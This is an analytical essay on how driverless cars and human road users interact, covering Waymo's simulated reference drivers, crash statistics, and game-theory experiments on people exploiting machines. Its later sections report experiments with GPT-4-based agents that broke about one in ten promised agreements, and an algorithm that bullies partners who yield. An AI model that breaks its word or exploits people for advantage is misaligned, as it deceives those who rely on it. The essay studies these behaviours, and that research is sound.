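Waymo has built more elaborate models. Waymo (2022) described one called NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. It never gets tired or distracted, so it is already unlike an average driver. Its successor, which Waymo (2026) calls ReD, for Reference Driver, also chooses between braking, swerving and doing both. The research behind it appears in Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*.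 At each moment the simulated driver goes through these steps:

1. She looks at the other car, but cannot read off its distance or speed. She has only the angle it takes up in her view and the rate at which that angle grows, and does not notice growth below a certain threshold.
2. She imagines a range of things the other car might do next. She favours those that respect the norms of the road, such as staying in lane and giving way when required, until the other car visibly breaks one.
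3. She compares what she expects to happen with what she wants, which is to keep up her speed, stay in her lane, avoid harsh braking or steering, keep a safe margin and not crash. The mismatch, which the model treats as surprise, builds up over time.
4. When enough surprise has built up, she makes a new plan, choosing from a limited number of options. Until then she carries on with the old one.
5. She acts, and needs 0.2 seconds to move her foot from one pedal to the other.

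The first step accounts for part of a human driver's delay. For a car of width w at distance d, with the gap closing at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of about

w × v / d²

Suppose the threshold is 0.003 radians per second, the car ahead is 1.8 metres wide and the gap is closing at 5 metres per second. Even an attentive driver will not notice that the gap is closing until she is about 55 metres away. A driverless car with radar or laser sensors does not have this limit, so it would have to ignore information from its sensors to match the reference driver.

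If people expect others to follow the norms until they see otherwise, they will be slow to react to a machine that departs from those norms. A car that follows an unfamiliar rule of its own may therefore make the careful drivers around it less safe, as well as the careless ones.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand until it matched human responses in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car drifting across the road. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on a third, in which a car from the right failed to give way. They aimed to reproduce what people do, while Waymo presents the result as a careful and competent driver. Typical and careful driving may be fairly close here, since people in a driving simulator are usually sober and watching the road, but a model of typical behaviour is not necessarily a standard of good behaviour.

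| Model driver | How it is specified | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Crashes divided by miles | A whole fleet, after millions of miles |
| Careful and competent driver | A phrase that courts and regulators interpret | Any conduct, including customs |
| Simulated reference driver | A program with set limits on perception and reaction | A single conflict, replayed on a computer |

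Waymo's software does well against NIEON, the older simulated driver. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reconstructed fatal crashes on a computer and replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move with Waymo's software. Across 16 conflicts, the software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84% for NIEON. The sample is small, and Scanlon and several co-authors work for Waymo, but the software left less risk than NIEON in every conflict.

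None of this settles whether a car should roll through a stop sign. Suryana and colleagues note that the United Nations models cover situations where everyone benefits from the same action, because nobody wants a crash. The models don't cover speeding with the flow of traffic or letting someone in, where one person's gain can delay another. Of the three, only the legal standard could resolve such cases, and it does so after the event.

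### Who hits whom

The best independent comparison with the average driver comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. The main difficulty in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) was making driverless cars' crashes comparable with people's. Until 2025, companies had to report almost any contact to the regulator, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. So the researchers read the companies' reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, setting aside the car's expensive sensors and company branding.

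The researchers began with 977 separate incidents and kept the 736 that were real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Only 159 of these passed the test, including doubtful cases. Of those, 64 involved Waymos with nobody at the wheel, which had covered about 50 million miles, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. That is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

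The breakdown by type is better evidence of how the cars fit in with human drivers. The ratio is Waymo's rate divided by the human rate, so 1 means no difference.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
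| Another vehicle ran into its rear | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side impact or angled | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Hit or hit by a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

If unfamiliar driving confuses people, a car that brakes where a person would not, or waits where a person would go, is likely to be hit from behind more often. This seemed to be happening in 2015, when in most of the first crashes involving automated test cars, human drivers ran into the back of slow-moving ones.

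The newer figures do not support that fear. In the study, other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 13 times in 50 million miles, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate. The uncertainty interval just includes the possibility of no difference, so this does not establish that Waymo's driving prevents such crashes, but there is no sign that it causes them. Other vehicles hit Waymos from behind over six times as often as the reverse, mostly because Waymos seldom run into anyone, so the ratio is not good evidence that people have trouble following them.

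The result might be different for minor crashes. The researchers judged 80% of all front-to-rear crashes in the automated cars' reports too minor to involve the police, and they had no comparable count of minor crashes between human drivers. If odd braking causes many minor crashes but few serious ones, this study would not show it.

There are other reasons for caution about the comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that its cars were driving on slower streets. The human figures cover whole urban areas, while Waymo's cover only the parts it served. In San Francisco the gap was just 35%. About half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, which reduces injuries without making the driving safer.

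Waymo's own figures are larger and a little more favourable. Waymo (2026) reported in June that over 220 million miles its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer with any injury, whoever was at fault. By September the total was 271 million miles and 841 fewer injury crashes (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). If the reduction was still 82%, Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

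That implies a human rate of 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, whereas the insurance institute found 1.49. Part of the gap is probably because Waymo's researchers add an estimate of unreported crashes to police figures. The institute still found a reduction of 81%, so the result does not depend on one way of counting.

About four fifths of those 271 million miles came after the institute's study period ended, so they include the more assertive driving of 2025. If the new style had led to many more injuries, the company's later figures should have shown a smaller reduction. They don't, though improvements elsewhere in the software could be hiding a modest rise.

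The crash record shows that a car can drive unlike people in many ways and still crash less often than they do, but not which of those differences matter. David Harkey, the institute's president, remarks in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that human drivers can be drunk, drowsy or distracted. Removing those lapses might account for the whole gap, and strict obedience to the law might add nothing or even make the car less safe. To find out, a company would have to run the same car on randomly chosen streets in two styles, one following the law and the other following local custom. Crash counts also leave out everything short of a crash. They would not include the Waymo that tried to pass the highway patrol, since it hit nobody, or a driver who had to brake hard behind a car that stopped for no reason she could see.

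### What passengers want

A taxi company also has to please the people inside the car. Symonds (2019), in *Warwick trial compares autonomous vehicle driving styles*, reports a University of Warwick experiment in which 43 volunteers rode in automated vehicles around a warehouse laid out like a town centre. Half took four rides in a machine-like style, and the rest took four in a style that imitated average human driving. The machine-like vehicle changed speed gradually and entered a junction without stopping if its sensors and radio link to other vehicles showed that the way was clear. The human-like vehicle stopped at every junction and edged out as if to look.

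Trust was almost the same for both. The machine-like style had a slight lead, which shrank over the four rides, and trust in both grew with each ride. Opinions differed most about junctions. Some passengers worried when the machine-like vehicle drove straight out, one of them on behalf of pedestrians and cyclists. Others found the human-like vehicle timid, and thought it a waste of good sensors to stop and peer round a corner. (Many real drivers would have rolled through, so the "human" style was in one respect more law-abiding than people are.)

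Matching each passenger's own style does not work well either. In 2017 Chandrayee Basu and four colleagues found that people preferred a car that drove considerably more defensively than they did. They chose the style they believed to be their own, but they actually drove more aggressively. A car that had learned from recordings of its owner's driving would have been more aggressive than the owner wanted.

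The driving style that passengers prefer may not suit other road users. A passenger feels every jolt and every minute of delay, but she doesn't have to guess what the car will do next, and may even have a screen that shows her. A cyclist at the junction has only the car's movement to go by. A car that stops and then edges out gives her a clear signal, whereas the smooth entry that impressed some of the Warwick volunteers could alarm her, because she doesn't know that the car has detected her. The warehouse trial gathered opinions only from the people on board. Passengers are also the ones who pay, which gives a company a reason to favour them when their preferences conflict with those of other road users. Their preference for defensive driving gives others some protection, but it is based on comfort and could change as people get used to the cars.

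### Making human drivers more like machines

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids think it is too narrow to ask only how far the machine should adapt to people. They describe automated cars as following rules strictly and optimising their driving, while human drivers bend the rules and drive just well enough for their purposes. This mismatch causes crashes, and in principle either side could adapt to the other. Nyholm and Smids propose that both should follow whichever conduct is morally and legally better, and they think this means human drivers should change in the case of speeding.

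They have fairly ordinary means in mind: devices that stop a car from exceeding the speed limit, locks that keep a drunk driver from starting the engine, and systems that warn of a collision ahead. They also suggest leaving some tasks in the automated car to a human, as long as an average person could do them.

Speed limiters on all cars would remove the conflict between law and custom over speeding. A lone car doing 65 is in the way when nearly everyone else is doing 75, but if limiters held everyone to 65, the lawful speed would also be the customary one, and nobody would gain by going slower or faster than the rest. A government can require limiters on every car, whereas a manufacturer can program only its own.

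One objection to speed limiters is that they take away freedom, and a Canadian lorry driver challenged one in court on those grounds. Nyholm and Smids reply that drivers have no legal or moral freedom to speed, so a limiter would only physically prevent them from doing what they already ought not to do. This reply works for ordinary speeding, but it is weaker for the rare occasions when a driver has good reason to exceed the limit, such as getting out of the path of a lorry, because a limiter that cannot detect the exception will block that too.

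Another objection is that a speed limiter undermines drivers' dignity by applying the law for them. Some legal theorists hold that the law respects people by leaving them to apply it to themselves. Nyholm and Smids answer that staying alive matters more on the road, and that drivers would still have plenty of other rules to follow by their own judgement.

They go further and argue that a safer way of travelling changes the duties of those who don't use it. Once automated cars are clearly safer, a person who still drives herself should either switch or accept extra precautions. When they wrote, they could only hope that automated cars would prove safer. Crash figures now support that claim for one company's cars on city streets, but not yet for freeways, snow or other manufacturers. Their proposal would also burden people because of a technology that many of them did not choose and cannot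 afford, although a limiter would be worth having even without driverless cars.

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to carry a system that warns the driver about speeding or eases off the accelerator, but the driver can override it. Older cars without the system will be on the road for decades, so the customary speed will change slowly if it changes at all. A limiter also doesn't affect customs such as edging forward or letting someone in. These are already legal, so a car that strictly followed the rules would not improve on what people do.

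## Do people exploit machines that they expect to cooperate?

Letting another driver in works as a custom because most people don't abuse it. A driver who pushes in at every opportunity gets home sooner, but she also gets angry looks and may feel a little ashamed. A driverless car can't give angry looks, and if people also feel no shame about pushing in front of it, a car that always gives way could spend much of its time waiting.

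In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of restraint with economic games. They ran nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States, recruited from an online labour market. Each person played one game, once, with either an anonymous human or a program, and could earn up to $2 on top of a 50-cent fee.

The researchers told participants truthfully which kind of partner they had. Those with a machine partner read that it was AI software that made its own choices. Most also read that it was being developed to respond to outcomes much as people do, for instance by considering the points both sides could earn. The program chose at random whether to cooperate, and did so as often as human players had in the same position, so on average the two kinds of partner differed only in how they were described.

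### Four games

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player can then share, for 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

In the other three games, both players choose at the same time. Each cell gives the participant's points, then the partner's. Each point was worth 2 cents.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the participant cooperates | Only the partner cooperates | Neither cooperates |
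|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 70, 70 | 0, 100 | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |
| Chicken | 70, 70 | 20, 100 | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 100, 100 | 0, 50 | 50, 0 | 50, 50 |

Participants also predicted what their partner would do. These were the results:

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with a machine | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected a machine to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
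| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The machine penalty is how much less people cooperate with a partner they believe to be a machine than with a person. It was about 40 percentage points for second players in Trust and about 13 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. The difference in Stag Hunt was not statistically significant.

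Participants expected about as much cooperation from a machine as from a person in every game, which is evidence against distrust as the explanation for their lower cooperation with machines. In Chicken, distrust should even have made them more cooperative, because a player who expects the other to push ahead gets 20 points by yielding and none by pushing. The clearest evidence comes from the second players in Trust, who had nothing to predict because their partner had already cooperated. Two thirds of them took the 100 points when that partner was a machine, compared with a quarter when it was a person.

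Another possibility is that people like to beat machines. Stag Hunt tests this, because a player who defects against a cooperative partner gets 50 points and leaves the partner with 0, but would have got 100 by cooperating. Of the people who expected a machine to cooperate, 91% cooperated too, compared with 98% of those who expected cooperation from a person. So people took advantage of machines mostly when they gained by it. However, the test only rules out a desire to win strong enough that people would give up 50 points for it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Trust, beating a cooperative machine also earns more points, so a milder rivalry could have played some part there.

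The evidence is much stronger for Trust than for the other games. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, the results for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken would both narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. When the researchers repeated Trust and Chicken with other descriptions of the machine, the penalty persisted in Trust but shrank in Chicken. They attribute this partly to participants being generally more cautious during the pandemic.

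### Guilt, and who gets the money

Karpus and colleagues used another game, which they called Reciprocity, to try to isolate kindness. The first player trusts the second, who hands the decision back despite having nothing to gain. The first player then either splits $2 equally or keeps it all. Of those who reached this last step, 43% split the money when their partner was a person and 22% when it was a machine. People who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if their partner was a machine.

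Guilt also differed between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared how 600 people in Japan and the earlier American participants played Trust and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Japan, 56% of second players in Trust shared with a machine and 66% with a person. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rates were almost identical, at 41% and 42%. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited a machine rated their guilt at 2.5 on average. The Americans rated theirs at 0.7 after exploiting a machine and only 1.5 after exploiting a person.

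Karpus and colleagues overstate their data when they describe the exploitation of machines as absent in Japan. Across both games, 61% of Japanese participants cooperated when they knew or expected that a machine would, compared with 69% when the partner was human. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. It does show that the gap between human and machine partners was smaller in Japan than in the United States, at least in the Trust game. The link with guilt is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that guilt restrained people. The researchers suggest that, if the games are a guide to traffic, driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York.

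In most of these experiments nobody received the machine's points, so a player who took 100 from it hurt no one, and "exploitation" is a little harsh. But a driverless car usually has a passenger, who loses time when somebody cuts in. In some of the 2021 experiments the machine's earnings went to an institution it represented, and people still took advantage of it in the Trust game.

*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment by economists at Universitat Jaume I in Spain. The artificial agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma on behalf of a person, which is closer to the case of the passenger. In games played once, people cooperated with the agent as readily as with a human. In games repeated a fixed number of times, they cooperated less with the agent than with a human, and were more likely to defect while expecting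 their partner to cooperate.

This pattern is strange because a partner can retaliate in a repeated game. People may have needed a few rounds to become confident that the agent would keep cooperating. Whatever the reason, having a human beneficiary did not protect the machine from exploitation when the game was repeated.

By contrast, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), a newer experiment, found that people's cooperation with a program based on the language model GPT-5.2 was high. The 126 participants chatted with the program while playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no fixed end. Conversation may make people treat a machine more like a partner, but two cars meeting at a junction can't hold a conversation.

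### Why reliable yielding invites pushing

Chicken is the closest of these games to a contest over who goes first. Suppose the other player yields with probability p. A player who yields can expect

70p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 50p

points, and a player who pushes ahead can expect

100p + 0(1 − p) = 100p.

Pushing earns more points than yielding when the other player yields more than 40% of the time (100p > 20 + 50p, where p is the probability that the other player yields). The program in the experiment yielded 69% of the time, as people did, so pushing was worth about 69 points and yielding about 55. Players who yielded therefore gave up about 14 points on average, and more of them were willing to do so for a person than for the program.

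If a machine always yields, a selfish player pushes ahead every time and gets 100 points to the machine's 20. If it never yields, she does best to yield, and the scores are reversed. A machine that predictably yields therefore invites exploitation, and it can deter this by predictably refusing to yield, provided that people know it will refuse before they choose. But refusing only changes who benefits, since the total is 120 points either way, less than the 140 they would share if both yielded.

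The game also prices a crash at 0 points, just 20 worse than being the one who yields. Suppose instead that a crash costs each side L points. Pushing ahead now pays only if the machine yields with a probability above

(20 + L) / (50 + L)

which rises quickly with L. But people don't always yield when they should. They misjudge a gap or fail to see the car, and a machine that never yields then hits them. If people push past a machine that always yields, it earns 20 points per encounter. A firm machine does better than that only if people fail to yield less often than 80 / (100 + L) of the time.

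| Cost of a crash to each side | Pushing pays if the machine yields more often than | Firmness pays the machine if people err less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 97.1% | 7.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.997% | 0.008% |

The middle column shows why people don't usually step out in front of human drivers. Nearly all drivers would brake, but the small chance that one won't is enough to deter pedestrians. The last column shows why a car cannot simply refuse to give way. Even a million points is worth only $20,000 at the experiment's rate, far less than a life, yet with a loss of that size, one mistake in 12,500 encounters is enough to make refusing the worse policy. The machine's score also doesn't reflect that a pedestrian suffers far more from the crash than the car does.

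### Pedestrians who know that the car will stop

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applied this reasoning to city streets before there were many driverless cars on them. It models crossing the road as a game of chicken. In ordinary traffic the pedestrian usually gives way, because the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. An automated car can't be drunk or distracted, and it obeys the law, so a pedestrian who leaves it enough room to brake can step out safely.

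In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary for planners, Millard-Ball imagines that, as a result, people would cross wherever they like, cyclists would ride in the middle of the lane, and children would play basketball in residential streets. Automated cars would become so slow in dense city centres that people would prefer to walk or cycle. He compares the passenger's experience to driving through a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds, in a passage quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*.

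Not all of this is exploitation. Millard-Ball notes that on most streets today pedestrians give way to cars even where pedestrians have priority. Someone who steps onto a crossing because the car will certainly stop is using a right that human drivers had made too risky to use. Stepping out between crossings to save ten seconds does take advantage of the car. The model predicts more of both, and a car's delay log would not show which of them caused a delay.

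Millard-Ball's work was only a model. When UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* profiled him, he had not yet tried stepping in front of an automated car, because he always noticed them too late.

### What drivers do around automated cars

The largest set of observations comes from *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 short recordings of traffic around Waymo's cars for moments when a human driver changed lanes into the space just ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 such lane changes ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles.

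| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Drivers typically left a gap two metres smaller ahead of the Waymo than ahead of a human driver, and the difference remained when the researchers compared only vehicles travelling at similar speeds. They suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car that they know won't speed up to close the gap, or may have noticed, correctly, that it brakes smoothly and reliably, so a smaller gap ahead of it is no more dangerous than a larger one ahead of a person.

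Drivers may also have accepted smaller gaps ahead of Waymos because they were pulling away faster. The median driver who cut in ahead of a Waymo was going 6.9 km/h faster than it was, compared with 3.8 km/h faster for cut-ins ahead of human-driven cars. Alhuraish and colleagues read the higher speed as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to make room, but a driver who is pulling away from the car behind can safely accept a smaller gap. Their comparison at similar speeds matched the speeds of the vehicles behind and did not remove this difference. The closest cut-ins, which are the most likely to cause a crash, were also rarer ahead of Waymos.

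Smaller studies also found that drivers leave automated cars less room. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field test in which 18 participants accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter distances around automated cars than around human-driven ones. In the simulator study by Broaddus and colleagues, drivers responded significantly differently to automated cars that yielded, cars that didn't and cars that reacted to the driver. Drivers evidently adjust to how a car behaves, as the Chicken calculation assumes, but this is not in itself exploitation, since going first when another car yields is ordinary driving.

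There is even less evidence on cyclists. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) includes a model of a cyclist at a junction who meets either a risk-averse automated car or a human driver who may be distracted. Such a model can show when the cyclist would benefit from not yielding, but not how many cyclists would do so. Karpus and colleagues cite a study of attitudes in which people in China found it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle in traffic than a human-driven one.

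None of these studies follows the same people over time, so they cannot show whether pedestrians take more advantage of cars as they learn that the cars will stop. Millard-Ball's prediction depends on that learning. Waymo's crash record gives no sign that people exploit its cars in dangerous ways, so for now any exploitation probably causes mostly delay.

### Cooperating only with those who cooperate

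People protect themselves from exploitation by cooperating on condition that others do. In *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018), 25 algorithms played a wide range of repeated games, and one called S++ did best overall. It works like this:

1. From the payoffs, it computes a set of strategies. Some aim for a particular split of the gains and punish a partner who departs from it. Others aim for a split without punishing, and one secures the highest payoff that no partner can prevent.
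2. It keeps an aspiration level α, the average payoff per round that it aims for, and sets aside every strategy that could not reach it.
3. It follows one of the remaining strategies for m rounds, earning R points per round on average.
4. It moves its aspiration towards what it earned: new α = λ^m × α + (1 − λ^m) × R, where λ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose S++ is playing Chicken with an aspiration of 70 and λ^m is 0.9. If its partner keeps pushing ahead and S++ earns 20 points a round, its aspiration falls to 65, then 60.5, and drops below 40 after nine updates in total. Until then, S++ keeps trying strategies that might do better than giving in. If the partner never relents, S++ eventually gives in.

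S++ cooperated well with copies of itself, but with people it reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. People did not cooperate consistently with one another either. Crandall and colleagues then let the players, including a version of the algorithm called S#, send messages from a fixed list, such as proposals and threats. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation between people, and also between people and S#. S# sent more threats and less praise than people did, and it usually did what it had proposed, whereas many people broke their word.

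The 66 participants in that experiment did not know whether their partner was a machine, and telling people that it is one can undo much of the benefit. In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2021) used S# to control a visible robot in 15-round games. According to Karpus and colleagues, the robot and its partners cooperated more efficiently than pairs of people did, though people still cooperated less with the robot than with one another. So conditional cooperation can work when people know their partner is a machine, though it may not make them as cooperative as they would be with a person.

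The main objection to punishing people who exploit machines is that it requires a second meeting. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car may never see that car again, so it may have no chance to punish her. A fleet could share what its cars learn, but it would have to recognise her or else be less considerate to everyone in a neighbourhood where some people had pushed ahead.

In Chicken, S++ first tries to bully a partner that uses the same algorithm, and becomes fair only when this fails. It keeps bullying partners that give in, so a machine designed this way to resist exploitation might exploit considerate people.

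It is also uncertain whether conditional help promotes cooperation more than unconditional help. In *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*, Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024) simulated human-like agents interacting with artificial ones. Machines that helped everyone, including defectors, could produce more cooperation than machines that helped only cooperators. However, the simulated agents only resemble people, and the result does not show how much the helpful machines lose.

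### A small chance of not stopping

On a street, where people meet a car only once, a designer could restore some of the uncertainty that human drivers create. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, built a small vehicle that does this. As it and a pedestrian approach the same point, it decides every half second whether to slow down. It becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but it is never certain to.

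Twenty-seven people each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. In encounters where the two would otherwise have met, the pedestrian went first in 57% and the vehicle in 43%. The experimenter kept moving the vehicle's starting point to make the contests close, so we can't infer much from that split. People became more likely to yield as the distance shrank, much as the theory predicts. Their behaviour fitted a model in which they would give up only about three seconds to avoid ending up in the same space as the vehicle. Soni and Fox suggest that people may have been avoiding a collision and also the discomfort of having the vehicle close to them. If so, a car could deter people by coming uncomfortably near, without threatening to hit them.

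For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, participants had to walk about three and a half times more slowly than usual, and a person on board could cut the power and had to do so three times. The participants involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would not have been so aggressive without this safeguard. They behaved as Millard-Ball's pedestrians do once they are sure that a car will stop. But the experiment had no vehicle that always yielded, so it cannot show how much uncertainty about whether the vehicle would yield deterred the other participants.

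In a game of Chicken where the penalty for a crash is 10,000 points, a self-driving car can make people lose points on average by pushing ahead if it refuses to yield in slightly more than 0.3% of encounters. But if people fail to yield 1% of the time by mistake, about 3 encounters in 100,000 end in a crash, which is one a day for a fleet with 33,000 encounters a day. With a larger, more realistic penalty, the car could refuse far less often, but then people would hardly ever see it refuse and would go on believing that it always stops. Refusals frequent enough for people to notice will injure some of them.

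It would also fall on the wrong people, because children and people with poor sight are more likely to make the mistake than someone deliberately exploiting the car. In an extension of the model that Soni and Fox describe, the stronger party yields less often and so wins more encounters, which is hard to defend as a rule for cars and pedestrians. Under a milder policy, a car would keep its speed only where it has priority and can still stop in time. Waymo's more assertive driving since 2025 may be a partial move towards this. The policy makes pushing in less comfortable, but anyone who knows that the car will brake at the last moment can still do it.

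### Recording and penalties

Penalties could deter people without any risk of a crash. In Chicken, a player facing a car that always yields gains 30 points by pushing ahead, earning 100 instead of 70. If one offender in a hundred pays a fine, it has to exceed 3,000 points, or $60 at the experiment's rate, to outweigh that gain. Unlike making the car firmer, fines can lead both sides to yield, for a total of 140 points, because the car can keep yielding.

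Recording the evidence would be easy, since automated cars already track the road users around them. The recordings that Alhuraish and colleagues used contain the movements of every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist that the Waymos detected. The objection to using such recordings is that a company would be collecting evidence against people who never agreed to deal with it, and would have a commercial interest in seeing them fined.

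Much of the behaviour is also legal. A pedestrian who uses a crossing has broken no rule, and a driver who moves into a seven-metre gap may not have broken one either. To stop them, a city would have to change the rules in favour of the cars. Millard-Ball writes that this could involve removing crossings, putting fences along the pavement and enforcing the law against jaywalking more strictly. He says the city could instead accept that pedestrians have the advantage, design the streets for them and let passengers out at the edge of the district.

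### Hiding which cars are automated

A pedestrian can exploit an automated car only if she can tell that it is one. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that as long as automated cars are few and hard to recognise, people may keep waiting to see whether a car has noticed them. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* describes a field experiment that supports this, in which drivers responded differently to automated cars only when they could identify them by sight.

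The protection fades as automated cars spread. Suppose human drivers yield 90% of the time, automated cars always yield, and a crash means losing 1,000 points. Pushing in front is then worthwhile once cars yield more than 97.1% of the time. If nobody can tell the cars apart, the average yield rate passes 97.1% when about 71% of cars are automated. After that, it is worth pushing in front of every car, including those with human drivers who may not stop. People could also learn to recognise an unmarked automated car by how readily it yields, or by its empty driver's seat, which is hard to hide.

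Hiding that a car is automated would also deprive careful people of information. A cyclist who knows that a car has no driver won't wait for a nod or try to catch someone's eye. Karpus and colleagues also worry that if machines pass as people, someone who can no longer be sure whether a partner is human may start to treat humans as badly as she treats machines.

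## Does it help when a machine copies human imperfection?

People take advantage of machines that always cooperate, and human partners don't always cooperate, so some researchers conclude that a machine would get on better with people if it shared some of their faults. But "imperfection" covers at least four things, all of which a driver at a junction can show. Her timing may vary randomly, so that she waits two seconds before pulling out one day and three the next. She may make an error of skill, such as misjudging the speed of an approaching car. She may fail to cooperate, by going when it is somebody else's turn. She may also display weakness, by hesitating or raising a hand in apology, whether or not she has done anything wrong. A designer could give a machine any one of these without the others.

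### Agents that sometimes break their word

The boldest claim, about lapses of cooperation, comes from *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024). Chinese students played a Prisoner's Dilemma with one another or with agents built on the language model GPT-4. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 80 and the other got 10. Each student played ten rounds, always with a new partner, and the pair exchanged four short messages before each choice.

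The agents differed only in a few lines of instructions. Cooperative agents were to maximise both players' points, and selfish agents only their own. Fair agents were to maximise their own points but also care about fairness and the other player, while giving themselves some priority. None of the instructions mentioned keeping or breaking promises.

The 1,152 participants formed eight groups of 144. In four groups, they knew what their partners were: one group played with people and the other three, 432 students in all, with "intelligent machines". In the remaining four groups, they knew only that a partner might be either. These are the results for the groups that knew:

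| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agent then broke it | Participant then broke it | Participants' cooperation, compared with human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 75.5% | – | 45.2% | – |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 9.6% | 56.8% | 3.8 points lower |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 0% | 68.2% | 16.9 points lower |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 71.7% | 79.2% | 26.5 points lower |

Only the fair agents drew about as much cooperation as people did. The uncertainty interval around the 3.8-point difference reaches 13 points, as large as the machine penalty Karpus and colleagues found in the same kind of game. A moderate penalty may therefore remain. But the difference was also small, at 2.2 points, in the groups that didn't know what they were playing with.

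The fair agents did not behave much like people, however. They broke about one in ten agreements, while people broke nearly half. Participants also broke their word to fair agents more often than to one another. Cooperation was still about as common with fair agents as between people, because the fair agents reached more agreements.

### Was it the broken promises?

Wang and colleagues think the occasional broken promise was part of what made the fair agents effective. They fitted a curve to the cooperation of the 432 students who knew they faced machines. If b is the share of promises that a student's partners broke, cooperation rises and falls with

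2.87b − 9.65b² + 5.96b³

This expression is highest at b = 0.18, when partners break about two promises in ten, and lowest at about 0.9, when they break about nine in ten. If the model has the usual logistic form, a student's odds of cooperating at the highest point are 1.27 times the odds with partners who never break a promise. At the lowest point, they are 0.41 times those odds.

However, the experiment did not vary the rate of broken promises separately from the agents' instructions. The cooperative agents never broke a promise, the fair ones occasionally did, and the selfish ones usually did. The left end of the curve therefore consists largely of students who met cooperative agents, and the hump consists largely of students who met fair ones. The curve would have the same shape if students preferred the fair agents for some other reason and merely tolerated the broken promises.

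The broken promises certainly didn't make cooperation more profitable. A player gains 10 points by defecting against a cooperator and 30 by defecting against a defector. If the partner defects with probability b, the average gain from defecting is

10(1 − b) + 30b = 10 + 20b

so each broken promise gives a selfish player slightly more reason to defect.

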